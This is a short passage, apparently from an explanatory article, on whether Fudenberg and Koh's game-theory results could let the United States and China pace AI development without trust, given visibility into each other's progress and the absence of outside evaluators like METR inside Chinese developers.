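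Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the two countries could pace each other without trust, as long as both thought the danger was high enough and each could see what the other was building. No outside evaluators are known to work inside Chinese developers on terms like METR's at Anthropic, so an American company would have to guess how far along its Chinese rivals were.
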